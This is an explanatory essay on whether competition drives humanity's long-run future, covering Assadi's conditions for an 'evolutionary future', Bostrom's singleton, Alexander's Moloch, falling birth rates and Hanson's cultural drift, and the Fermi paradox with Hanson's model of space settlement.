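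A country might also conquer the rest of the world after a burst of growth. Industrialisation raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Assadi suggests that a similar burst could raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last. Even if the risk of collapse were 1 per cent a century, a world government would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years.

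Strong multilateral coordination would not require a ruler. Assadi's example, from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved one place along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone who took a good place out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was. Stone Age foragers could hardly have policed wheat this way, since a band in one valley couldn't see what people were planting in the next. States have managed something comparable on a global scale with the ozone treaty.

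Even rational states that can watch each other may fail to reach agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the losses of war by splitting the land 60–40 in that country's favour. But the extra land would make that country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more the following year. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as large deposits that a country would forfeit if it broke its word, or reliable lie detectors that would let leaders prove their intentions, though he adds that technology might help liars just as much.

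People with a strong defensive advantage don't need to coordinate, because they can ignore their competitors and survive. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible example. The sea protected the foragers there without a treaty until farming peoples could reach the most remote islands by ship. But the protection lasted only until technology improved. Britain founded a penal colony in the Andamans in 1858, and disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by foraging and drive visitors away, but Indian law now also forbids anyone to land there, so their independence depends partly on a government they had no part in choosing.

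### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The right-hand side is the probability that none of the three conditions holds. The second and third factors are conditional on the earlier conditions failing, because the conditions are related. For example, governments that distrust one another too much to form a world government may also be too distrustful to coordinate.

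If the three factors are, to use invented numbers, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.39. Someone who accepts these numbers must think that an evolutionary future is at least 39 per cent likely, provided that humanity doesn't die out first. If she puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, the figure falls to 31 per cent. Both figures are minimums because a world government could exist without restraining competition.

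The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If it is only 50 per cent likely then, the 39 per cent figure falls to about 20 per cent. Assadi himself mentions evidence that competition is weaker than this assumption requires. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this puts them at a disadvantage. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries with no obvious competitive benefit.

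He suspects that this freedom is temporary. People now live well above subsistence, but if wealth stops growing while populations keep rising, they may again have nothing to spare beyond what they need to survive. Technology also now changes conditions so fast that one set of institutions rarely has time to drive out the others, but that could happen if progress slows. These arguments make an evolutionary future plausible but not certain. Selection also sometimes favours things people value, as it did when Huxley's orderly tribes outgrew the disorderly ones, so competition might produce a future that many people would have chosen anyway.

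### Bostrom's case for a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that only a singleton could control such a process. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Some spend part of their time on art, humour, play and friendship, while others only work and make copies. Bostrom thinks these pastimes once helped people attract mates and allies. If they no longer bring any advantage, the minds that have given them up will take over. In his bleaker version, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is highly advanced but no one in it is conscious.

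A community could try to protect minds that value things besides work, perhaps by taxing other minds to support them. But the tax would slow the community's growth, and a community without the tax would overtake it, as the farmers overtook the bands that refused to farm. Bostrom concludes that such a policy has to cover every competitor, which requires an agency with no rivals.

According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, this agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and must effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if everyone adopted it and it coordinated them well enough. Such a code could spread because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. But a government of the whole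 earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom's conclusion is therefore closer to Assadi's than it seems. If states coordinated well enough to stop any one of them from breaking their agreement, Bostrom could call the result a singleton, even without a world government. The two differ mainly on defence. A community that can't be conquered or crowded out can keep its art and play however fast its neighbours multiply. It will become a tiny fraction of the total, but that matters only if it wanted to shape everyone's future rather than keep its own values.

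Assadi says Bostrom's digital minds could lead to an evolutionary future, but he also thinks artificial intelligence might help prevent one. Rulers die and their successors disagree with them, whereas a machine need not age, and its owners could restore an earlier copy if its goals began to drift. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because systems like today's may find their own code about as hard to understand as we find our brains. Even code that people can read may mislead them. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software that appeared to inspect dismantled nuclear weapons honestly but would accept fakes, and the winner succeeded.

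### Alexander's Moloch and Ricón's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised the name "Moloch" for traps of this kind in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who had borrowed it from an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. *Moloch*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the forces that keep competitors stuck in collective action problems. Scientists, for instance, spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do, and end up with no more money in total. Alexander includes the rise of farming among his examples.

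Alexander personifies the trend to emphasise that nobody is in charge of it, whereas Ord pictured humanity as a person to ask what it ought to do. Alexander doesn't believe that a god is behind the trend, and in a passage quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he writes about "the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

Alexander also considers a single community that builds a wall, keeps out dangerous ideas and makes its economy serve human interests. He thinks foreign armies, diseases or products would eventually destroy it. He therefore wants a "Gardener" for the entire universe, a superintelligent machine that cares about human values. This Gardener resembles Huxley's administrator, but Huxley thought nobody was intelligent enough for that role.

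José Luis Ricón replied on his blog, Nintil, that people can often escape such traps by themselves. Alexander had imagined a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone hates the rule but obeys for fear of the others. Ricón answered that someone would eventually complain over dinner. Her family would discover that they all agreed, so they wouldn't kill her, and the news would spread from friend to friend until the system collapsed. People only need to find out what the others think to escape this trap, because nobody benefits from the shocks.

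Alexander's lake is harder to clean up. A thousand fish farms each earn 1,000 dollars a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so nobody makes a profit. A filter costs 300 dollars a month. If all the owners install one, they each earn 700 dollars, but an owner who then switches his off earns 999 while the others earn 699. Ricón proposes a contract that binds the owners only if all of them sign, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. Because a single refusal would void the contract, each owner has to choose between earning 700 dollars and earning nothing.

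Ricón recognises that one owner could refuse to sign unless the others pay him. If that owner demanded 100 dollars from each of them, he would make 100,600 dollars a month and they would make 600 each. Ricón expects a court to settle such cases by deciding whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake. His solution therefore depends on a court with authority over everyone around the lake. States largely lack such a court, and prehistoric farmers and foragers had none.

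The spread of farming also differs from the lake because selection can turn one cheat into the majority. In an ordinary collective action problem like the lake, a group can live with a few cheats. If 999 owners keep their filters running and one does not, the 999 can go on earning 699 dollars a month indefinitely. The cheat gets richer, but he doesn't replace them unless he uses the money to buy them out. But if 99 foraging bands tolerate a single band of farmers, the farmers multiply and their descendants try to take the foragers' land.

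Ricón denies that farming belongs on Alexander's list. He thinks people suffered from ignorance about diet and from their taste for war, and that the ideal solution was to eat better and stop fighting, not to forage forever. Better-fed farmers would have suffered less. But foragers who knew all about nutrition would still have been outnumbered by neighbouring farmers. And even if most people had lost their taste for war, the few who kept it could have taken the others' land.

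His argument is stronger for modern economies. People can foresee a meteorite and prepare for it, which natural selection can't do, and firms can copy a rival's idea without waiting for their own to fail. Competitors can also stop competing, as PayPal and X.com did when they merged in 2000. Ricón accepts that minds which copy themselves, or a superintelligence with the wrong goals, would be much harder to deal with, and he doesn't claim to have a solution. He would rather rely on many overlapping institutions and a little altruism than on a single Gardener. This approach is close to Assadi's second condition, and it could stop an evolutionary future only if those institutions covered every important competitor.

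### If the only agent has bad goals

An agency strong enough to redirect a trend for everyone could also impose its mistakes on everyone. Bostrom points out that a world of many states limits the damage one bad government can do. Its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better-run countries give reformers an example to follow. None of these checks would help under a bad singleton, which might also last forever if its surveillance were good enough to stop opponents from organising.

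Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* that a global dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its leaders would have less need to borrow ideas from abroad, and they could stay in power by forbidding all change, which is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. Competition forces states to do things they would rather not do, but it also punishes some of the worst governments.

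Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how bad an evolutionary future would be, which Assadi leaves open. Suppose the best future is worth 100, a permanent tyranny −100 and an evolutionary future 40. A singleton is a good bet only if it has more than a 70 per cent chance of turning out well. The chance must be above 90 per cent if an evolutionary future is worth 80, and above 50 per cent if it is worth 0. These numbers are invented too, but anyone who recommends a singleton has to make a judgement of this kind.

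Caution seems to favour waiting, because a divided world can still unite later, whereas nobody could undo a permanent singleton. But waiting is also risky because, as Assadi notes, competition can change what people value, so those who finally choose may no longer want what their ancestors wanted. If a council of foragers had voted on farming, it might have rejected it, but their farming descendants five thousand years later would probably have voted to keep it.

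It also matters who makes the choice. Assadi says that if machines ran the world and never changed their goals, humanity would have chosen its future as long as "some group of humans" had decided those goals. By that standard, a few dozen engineers could choose for everyone, and most people would have no more say than the foragers did. It would be more accurate to say that the engineers had chosen humanity's future, even if they chose well.

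Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be a more promising aim than world government. States can agree to restrict one dangerous practice and stay independent in everything else, so a bad decision does less harm and some states can push to reverse it. But they have to recognise each harmful trend early enough to negotiate about it, and an advantage of 0.1 per cent a year would be easy to miss.

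## Falling birth rates: whether a culture can go wrong while its members choose freely

Farmers replaced foragers largely because they raised more children. Today people in most countries have fewer children than their grandparents did, and often too few to replace themselves. Hardly anyone forces them to, and each couple may be content with its decision. The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless thinks something has gone wrong with the culture these couples share. He worries that competition between cultures has become too weak to correct their mistakes, whereas Assadi worries that competition will lead humanity to a future almost no one wants.

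### How far birth rates have fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she went through life with a given year's birth rates at each age. Leaving migration aside, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick argue that humanity is now probably below replacement for the first time. They estimate at most 2.19 children per woman in 2026, against a worldwide replacement rate of 2.20, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They accept that such a small difference could be a measurement error.

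In a country with 1.4 children per woman, each generation is two thirds the size of the last (1.4 ÷ 2.1). If one generation has 100 people, the next five have 67, 44, 30, 20 and 13. The table compares this with three actual countries, assuming their 2025 rates never change.

| | Children per woman | Next generation as a share of this one | Fifth generation of descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.57 | 75% | 23% |
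| Country at 1.4 | 1.4 | 67% | 13% |
| Thailand | 0.87 | 41% | 1.2% |
| South Korea | 0.80 | 38% | 0.8% |

The American figure is a Wall Street Journal calculation that To Vima published, the Thai one comes from Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, and the Korean one from The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

Rates do change, however. South Korea's fell to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world, but reached 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026, after births rose for 27 months in a row, as The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports. Timing may explain some of this. When women postpone having children, the rate drops below the number they will eventually have, then recovers when they have them. Between 2020 and 2025, the birth rate fell by almost a third among Korean women in their late twenties and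 rose by nearly a quarter among those in their late thirties.

The world's population is still growing because the large generations born a few decades ago are now having children and older people are living longer. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056. They point out that between 2015 and 2024 the UN cut its projection for 2100 from 11.2 billion to 10.2 billion.

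### What people want and what they do

Many people have fewer children than they would like. In a 2024 government survey, South Koreans wanted 1.89 children on average, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again* (2026). That is more than twice the number they are having.

The American evidence is mixed. The epidemiologist Alison Gemmill told McPhillips, Wallace and Luhby (2026), in *US fertility rate dropped to another record low in 2025*, that women have fewer unintended pregnancies than they used to, which is a gain in freedom. But a Chicago fertility doctor said that her largest group of patients want children and have not found the right partner. Gemmill added that in a competitive and unequal society, many future parents feel that a child needs far more time and money than one did 20 years ago.

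That pressure can create a collective action problem. Suppose parents pay for tutoring to get their children into better universities. If they all pay, the universities admit much the same children as before, but each child costs more to raise and some couples stop at one. No couple can bring the price down alone. Subsidies may not help much if parents spend them on more tutoring. Singapore has subsidised parenthood for many years and has set aside almost 7 billion Singapore dollars for marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate still fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

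Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick consider housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and find that none of these alone can explain the worldwide decline in birth rates. They acknowledge that they are speculating when they suggest that modern societies make large families more expensive and reduce the disadvantages of having no children.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

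Hanson regards low fertility as a symptom of a wider problem, which he explains in Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He says natural selection also works on culture, because people copy skills, habits and norms from one another, and those that work better tend to spread. Like the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he thinks this process explains human success better than individual intelligence does.

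Some behaviour can vary from person to person, but some has to be the same for everyone in a group. An employee may write her private notes however she likes, but she has to follow the company's rules for official documents. If those rules are bad, she can't adopt better ones by herself to show that they work. The company has to change them, or lose business to companies with better rules. Hanson thinks that norms about marriage, education and raising children are like the company's rules, because neighbours, employers and the law all enforce them. His most extreme example is organ donation, by which he seems to mean selling organs, since only Iran has a legal market in kidneys. Nobody elsewhere could try such a market, even if it were a good idea.

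Selection can therefore improve shared norms only by favouring some cultures over others. This works well only if there are many different cultures, those with bad norms suffer for it, circumstances change slowly enough for selection to keep up, and norms don't change too much for other reasons. Hanson thinks all four conditions have become worse since 1700. He compares the process to driving on a winding road, where a car stays on the road if the driver can see clearly, goes slowly and has working steering, but crashes if enough of these go wrong.

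| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, with elites who share one culture |
| Penalty for bad norms | Famine, disease or absorption by neighbours | Weak, since most countries are richer, healthier and more peaceful |
| Speed of change in conditions | World economy doubled in about a thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty |
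| Speed of change in norms | Slow, because people tried to keep old customs | Fast, because activists and youth movements seek change |

Hanson concludes that important norms now change for reasons that have little to do with whether they help a culture last. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he explained that drift is the change that remains after excluding changes people may have evolved to make in certain circumstances, such as when they become rich, and changes that selection may favour. He expects a decline like that of the Roman Empire, in which population falls first, then the economy, then innovation. Insular religious groups with many children would eventually take over.

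Hanson's picture of hundreds of thousands of cultures in 1700 is too simple, because neighbouring villages often had the same religion, language and marriage customs. Over most of north-western Europe, women married in their mid-twenties and many never married, a pattern the statistician John Hajnal described in 1965. Thousands of villages shared this norm, so competition between them could not have tested it. If Hanson counted cultures by their marriage customs, he would find far fewer in 1700 and a smaller loss of variety since then.

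The fertility figures also fit Hanson's account only partly. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick separated a trend common to 236 countries and territories from country-specific trends, and found that the country-specific trends have recently become the main driver of the decline. If a single world culture were responsible, we might expect fertility to fall in step across countries, although they could also be adopting the same norms at different times. The recent fall has been greatest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. These women are not the international elite that Hanson describes, so he would have to show that they are copying it.

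### Why Hanson blames the culture and not the person

A couple in Seoul who have one child may be responding sensibly to the price of housing and to what schools and grandparents expect of them. Hanson criticises those expectations, which no single couple sets. He thinks people who argue about which side in a culture war has bad motives miss this, because both sides belong to a culture that is drifting.

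He draws support from business. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that industries improve mostly when good companies replace bad ones, because companies rarely reform themselves. Managers can dismiss almost anyone and can make a fortune by repairing a failing company's culture, yet they usually fail. A citizen who wants to change a whole nation's norms has much less power and much less to gain.

Hanson has known many unconventional people, and he tells Ivan that their oddities rarely last. Every decade or so they take up something new, and their children go to college and become odd in other ways. A couple who have six children depart from the trend toward smaller families, but the departure lasts only one generation if those children have an average of 1.4 each.

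This understates how much individual dissenters can help to change a culture. Hanson himself blames youth movements for much of the change in norms over the past century, and those movements began with a few people whom others copied. His argument supports the narrower conclusion that when dissenters win, it is usually for reasons unrelated to whether their norms will help the culture survive.

### Insular groups as rebels

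Hanson expects insular groups to succeed where individuals fail, because they can pass unusual norms on to their children. His main examples are the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, and the Amish, who are Protestants living mostly in the United States. The Amish number about 400,000, and Hanson says their population has doubled every 20 years for more than a century. He thinks they don't own cars because people who travel by horse and buggy mix mainly with their neighbours. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

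The Amish have not followed the trend towards small families and could eventually change its direction, though nobody planned that. They have no central authority, but each congregation of a few dozen families agrees its own rules and can expel members who break them. A congregation may therefore be a group agent, but the Amish as a whole are not.

A population of 400,000 that doubles every 20 years will reach about 410 million in 200 years. A community grows at roughly that rate if couples have six children who reach adulthood, 85 per cent of the children stay in the community, and a generation lasts 27 years. Small changes in these assumptions greatly change the final number.

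| Children per couple | Share who stay | Population after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 410 million |
| 6 | 65% | 56 million |
| 4 | 85% | 20 million |
| 4 | 65% | 2.8 million |
| 3 | 65% | 330,000 |

Researchers generally estimate that at least 85 per cent of Amish children now stay, a higher share than in the mid-twentieth century. But customs can change. The Hutterites, a related group who share their property, had about ten children per married woman around 1950 and roughly half as many by the end of the century. The Amish who stayed in Europe gradually gave up their separate way of life, and their last congregation joined the Mennonites in 1937. As land has become more expensive, many American Amish men have taken jobs outside farming, and families who don't farm tend to be smaller.

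Growth itself would force other changes. The Amish refuse military service and rely on outsiders for hospitals, courts and defence, which 400,000 people can do much more easily than 400 million. Like the foragers of North Sentinel Island, they also depend on a government that leaves them alone, and voters may be less willing to exempt a large minority.

Hanson compares these groups to the early Christians, who he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries and then took over the Roman Empire. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated similar growth in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), but he attributed most of it to conversion. The Amish attract very few converts, so they would have to match that growth almost entirely through births.

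Another difficulty, raised by Ivan, is that some people always leave strict communities and may keep the surrounding culture going. For centuries, more people died in European cities than were born there, but the cities survived because migrants kept arriving from the countryside. Suppose a low-fertility majority of 100 people shrinks to 67 in a generation. A neighbouring group of 33 people with six children per couple has 99 children, and if a third of them join the majority, it returns to 100. In the United States, however, only about one person in 850 is Amish, so those who leave make almost no difference. Hanson replies that people must also find the majority culture attractive enough to join, and that they will have less reason to join once it has shrunk.

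### When large families run in families

Selection can favour larger families even if nobody joins a sect. If people tend to have about as many children as their parents did, those from large families will make up a growing share of each generation. Suppose 90 of every 100 people belong to families with 1.4 children per woman, the other 10 belong to families with 3, and all children go on to have families the same size as their parents'. The population shrinks from 100 to 74, then 60, then 56 over three generations. By then most people belong to the larger families, and in the fourth generation the population grows to 59.

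Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied this idea to UN projections in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The UN assumed that fertility in countries where it had already fallen would settle around a long-run level. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In their projections, fertility rose over time and world population grew larger than the UN expected.

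Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist reached a more qualified conclusion in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014). In their model, people acquire lifestyles from their parents and from the rest of society, and some lifestyles lead to smaller families. With a fixed set of lifestyles, fertility eventually recovers. But if new lifestyles that reduce fertility keep appearing quickly enough, it can stay low indefinitely, because people who resisted one such lifestyle may adopt the next. This resembles Hanson's worry that norms change faster than selection can correct them.

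In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the population will probably peak and then fall quickly, and that high-fertility groups are unlikely to prevent this. Birth rates have been falling for generations, even though some families and communities were always larger than others. For a high-fertility group to grow, the number of children per woman multiplied by the share who follow their parents in having large families must exceed 2.1. If women in the group have 3 children each, more than 70 per cent of those children must do so in every generation.

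In most populations, parents and children resemble each other only weakly in family size. The Amish show that a community can keep the resemblance strong by limiting its children's exposure to other ways of life. It is much less certain that any community can do this for two centuries.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson would like to see ten or a hundred times as many attempts to found insular communities, because few succeed. He admits that most people dislike cults and would not want to subsidise them. He also considers letting markets run more of life, including government and child-rearing. His example is a profit-making orphanage that sells the children it has raised when they turn 18. Firms competing this way would try many methods and might well increase the number of births, but the children would lose their freedom for the sake of the culture's survival. Hanson knows that most people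 hate the idea and doesn't favour it himself.

His preferred remedy is futarchy, a form of government he invented, in which people choose goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. He doubts that voters would accept sacrifices to prevent cultural drift, but they might accept them for an inspiring goal that a declining civilisation could not reach, such as having a million people live in space or making people immortal. The markets would then favour policies that prevented decline. In 2025, according to Bored Reading, he gave futarchy only an "off chance" of solving the problem. In a summary that Bored Reading reproduces, he also wrote that most solutions offer humanity "little conscious collective control over its future". In *Directed Culture Trials*, Hanson warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death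 and fragmentation.

In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson argues that weak selection has let people return to forager values. Farming societies needed hierarchy and obedience, but now that people are rich and safe, they prefer equality and decisions by discussion. To test this, he asked three AI language models to list and classify cultural changes in the West. Of the changes since 1926 that they could classify, 89 per cent were towards forager values, compared with 37 per cent between 1400 and 1726. This is weak evidence, because the models both chose and classified the changes, and their answers may reflect a familiar story about modern progress. Hanson thinks much of present civilisation can still be saved if people adopt more accountable institutions and give more weight to what helps a society last.

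He thinks AI systems might bring back strong selection, since people could make copies until competition was fierce. But the copies might all share one culture, which could drift as ours does.

### What it means for a culture to go wrong

Researchers dispute the comparison with natural selection. Steven Pinker argued in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that groups don't copy themselves with random errors as genes do, so describing their success as selection often adds little to the history of which groups won. Other researchers think cultures do undergo selection, but slowly. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by groups replacing one another.

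Cultures can also change faster by imitation, without any of them dying out. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan's essay about the interview, suggests that by 1870 states everywhere had seen Britain's success and were copying it. A rich country with high fertility might attract imitators in the same way. Israel has nearly three children per woman, and even secular Jewish women there have around two. This suggests that wealth and technology don't have to lead to very low fertility, though Israel's religion and history would be hard to copy.

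Ivan also doubts that a smaller population would stop innovating. Hanson relies on growth models in which people produce new ideas, and the economist Charles Jones showed in one such model that growth can end when population declines. But Jones wrote that his results were "not a forecast". Boyd thinks universities and research institutes have made progress depend less on population size, though he would worry more if only 100,000 people were left.

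Even if Hanson is right about selection, a shrinking culture may not have gone wrong for anyone. A culture, like humanity as a whole, has no clear interests apart from those of its members. If everyone in a village wanted one child, had one and was well looked after in old age, the village would eventually disappear without having failed any of them. South Korea is different, because many people there want more children than they have, and a smaller workforce will have to support more pensioners. In that sense, a culture can go wrong while its members choose freely, because each chooses under norms and prices that most of them might prefer to change.

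Hanson is also concerned because he expects the Amish and Haredim to reject open intellectual inquiry, which he values most in his own culture. Ivan finds this reasoning suspiciously circular, because Hanson asks people to care more about what survives and also wants to save things that selection may remove. Hanson can answer that a value must survive to do any good, so people should choose the few things they care about most and combine them with norms that last. But he hesitates to make open inquiry an official goal of his futarchy, because each extra goal would make it harder to prevent collapse. Without that goal, the markets might recommend a policy that saved the population by restricting inquiry.

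## Settling space: when one dissenting group decides the outcome

A community around another star would have no outside government within reach, unlike the Amish or the people of North Sentinel Island, and it could grow for thousands of years before anyone interfered. Scientists have been thinking about such settlers for decades, mainly to explain why none have come to Earth.

### Why nobody has come

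The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars and is about ten billion years old. If even a few of them had produced civilisations capable of interstellar travel, one should have reached us long ago. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everyone was. According to *Social Science Perspective on the Fermi Paradox*, researchers have proposed several dozen explanations, and more than half rely on assumptions about how aliens behave.

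A common suggestion is that advanced civilisations choose not to expand. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) quotes two versions. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with stable and highly ethical ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their weapons, so those that lasted long enough to settle the galaxy would be the least likely to conquer it.

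Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, had already objected to explanations of this kind. He granted that the inhabitants of an imaginary planet, Vega III, might have had no wish to visit Earth in 600,000 BC. But their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might the inhabitants of any other planet. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, call this the "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of taking a reason that could explain one culture's behaviour and applying it to every culture of every species, for all time. They add that even a single species has more than one culture. Europeans before the fifteenth century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, yet small groups of them did it twice.

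The scientist and novelist David Brin similarly argued in *The Great Silence* (1983) that diversity tends to prevail unless something enforces conformity. Even a short visit could have had lasting effects. Brin points out in *Xenology* that primitive microbes were the only life on Earth for two billion years, and visitors who were careless with their rubbish during that time would have changed everything that followed.

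A small calculation shows how demanding the explanation is. Suppose 1,000 groups could settle the galaxy, and each decides independently whether to do so.

| Chance that each group refrains | Chance that all 1,000 refrain |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

If each of 1,000 groups is independently 99 per cent likely to refrain from settling space, the chance that they all refrain is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. If they face the choice in each of a hundred eras, the chance that nobody ever leaves is about 0.00005 even when each group is 99.99 per cent likely to refrain each time.

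The dissenters would not need fast ships either. Wright and colleagues imagine settlers who travel no faster than our interplanetary probes and launch one ship from each colony every 10,000 years. Stars drift past one another, so each colony keeps coming near new ones. This prevents colonies that have stopped expanding from hemming in the others, as they did in some earlier models. Wright and colleagues conclude that these settlers would fill the galaxy in at most a billion years, a tenth of the galaxy's age.

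The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the groups decide independently. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some discovery, perhaps about the damage dust does to ships, persuades every group to stay at home, and that otherwise each group independently has a 98 per cent chance of staying. Each group is still 99 per cent likely to stay at home, but the chance that they all do rises from 0.004 per cent to about 50 per cent.

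Sagan and Newman's argument assumes that every surviving civilisation is peaceful, but peaceful people may also want to travel. Wright and colleagues note that colonists need not be aggressive or short of room, since one ship every 10,000 years is enough, whatever the reason for sending it. A civilisation is also less likely to destroy itself once it has a self-supporting colony, because the colonists can resettle the home planet after a disaster.

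Central enforcement would also help, by reducing the number of decisions that matter. If the 1,000 groups belong to ten civilisations, and each civilisation can stop its own members from leaving, the chance that nobody leaves is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent. But each civilisation would have to keep this control for as long as it lasted. If one civilisation tried to police the others, it would have to spread across the galaxy, and we would then need to explain why its police had not come here.

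Defenders of the explanation can also say that very few civilisations have ever existed, so only a few had to refrain from settling space. Wright and colleagues observe that this comes close to accepting Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

### Settlers selected for speed

The same reasoning applies to our descendants. Even if most of them prefer to stay at home, or to settle a few nearby stars with care, the galaxy could still go to the few who want all of it. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. His 1998 paper describes what to expect if they don't coordinate.

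Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A ship, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis, founds a colony and builds up resources until the colony can launch seeds of its own. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because nobody could enforce a claim against settlers travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies are free to act on their own values, and those values vary. The expected number of new colonies that each one founds, before allowing for oases that others have already taken, is

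G = N / A

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. A colony can increase N by waiting longer, but then it falls behind.

Suppose one colony spends 500 years building 1,000 seeds, of which one in a hundred survives, so it founds ten new colonies. A second colony launches 100 seeds after 200 years and founds only one, but that one has a 300-year lead. If its descendants do the same, they will be 3,000 years ahead after ten generations and will reach each new star first. In general, whenever frontier colonies can found more than one successor each, some will give up the extra successors for speed and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1, when each frontier colony launches a great many seeds, of which on average only one survives to found another colony.

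No settler has to want this outcome. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind, if they keep their ancestors' preferences, hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. The region behind the frontier is therefore quiet and full of unused resources, much like the space around us. This reverses Papagiannis's explanation for the silence, since here it results from unrestrained competition. Hanson also listed traces such a wave should have left, including a wall of activity at some distance from us and a nearby shortage of whatever resources support the fastest growth. When he wrote, nobody had yet looked for them carefully enough to test the model.

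Under this model, settlers who care about something besides speed could lose the race and still inherit a great deal, if the winners had not burned it. Hanson says that perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is its neglect of later waves, which would live on what the first wave left. A later wave that starts from the same place and moves at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed covers about half as much space in the same time, because 0.79 cubed is 0.49.

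### Locusts and the strategy-stealing assumption

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to this problem in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?". He argues that people often confuse two ways competition can go badly. One is a collective action problem, such as a wasteful race that an enforceable agreement could slow down for everyone's benefit. In the other, those with good values lose because their values are a handicap, and the winners have no reason to make such an agreement.

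Many writers on the future assume that good values are not a handicap, because agents who hold them can copy whatever works for their rivals. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a name he takes from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives is competing against a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both first need stars, ships and defences, so they can behave identically until they use what they have gathered. If they start as equals, each should end up with about half.

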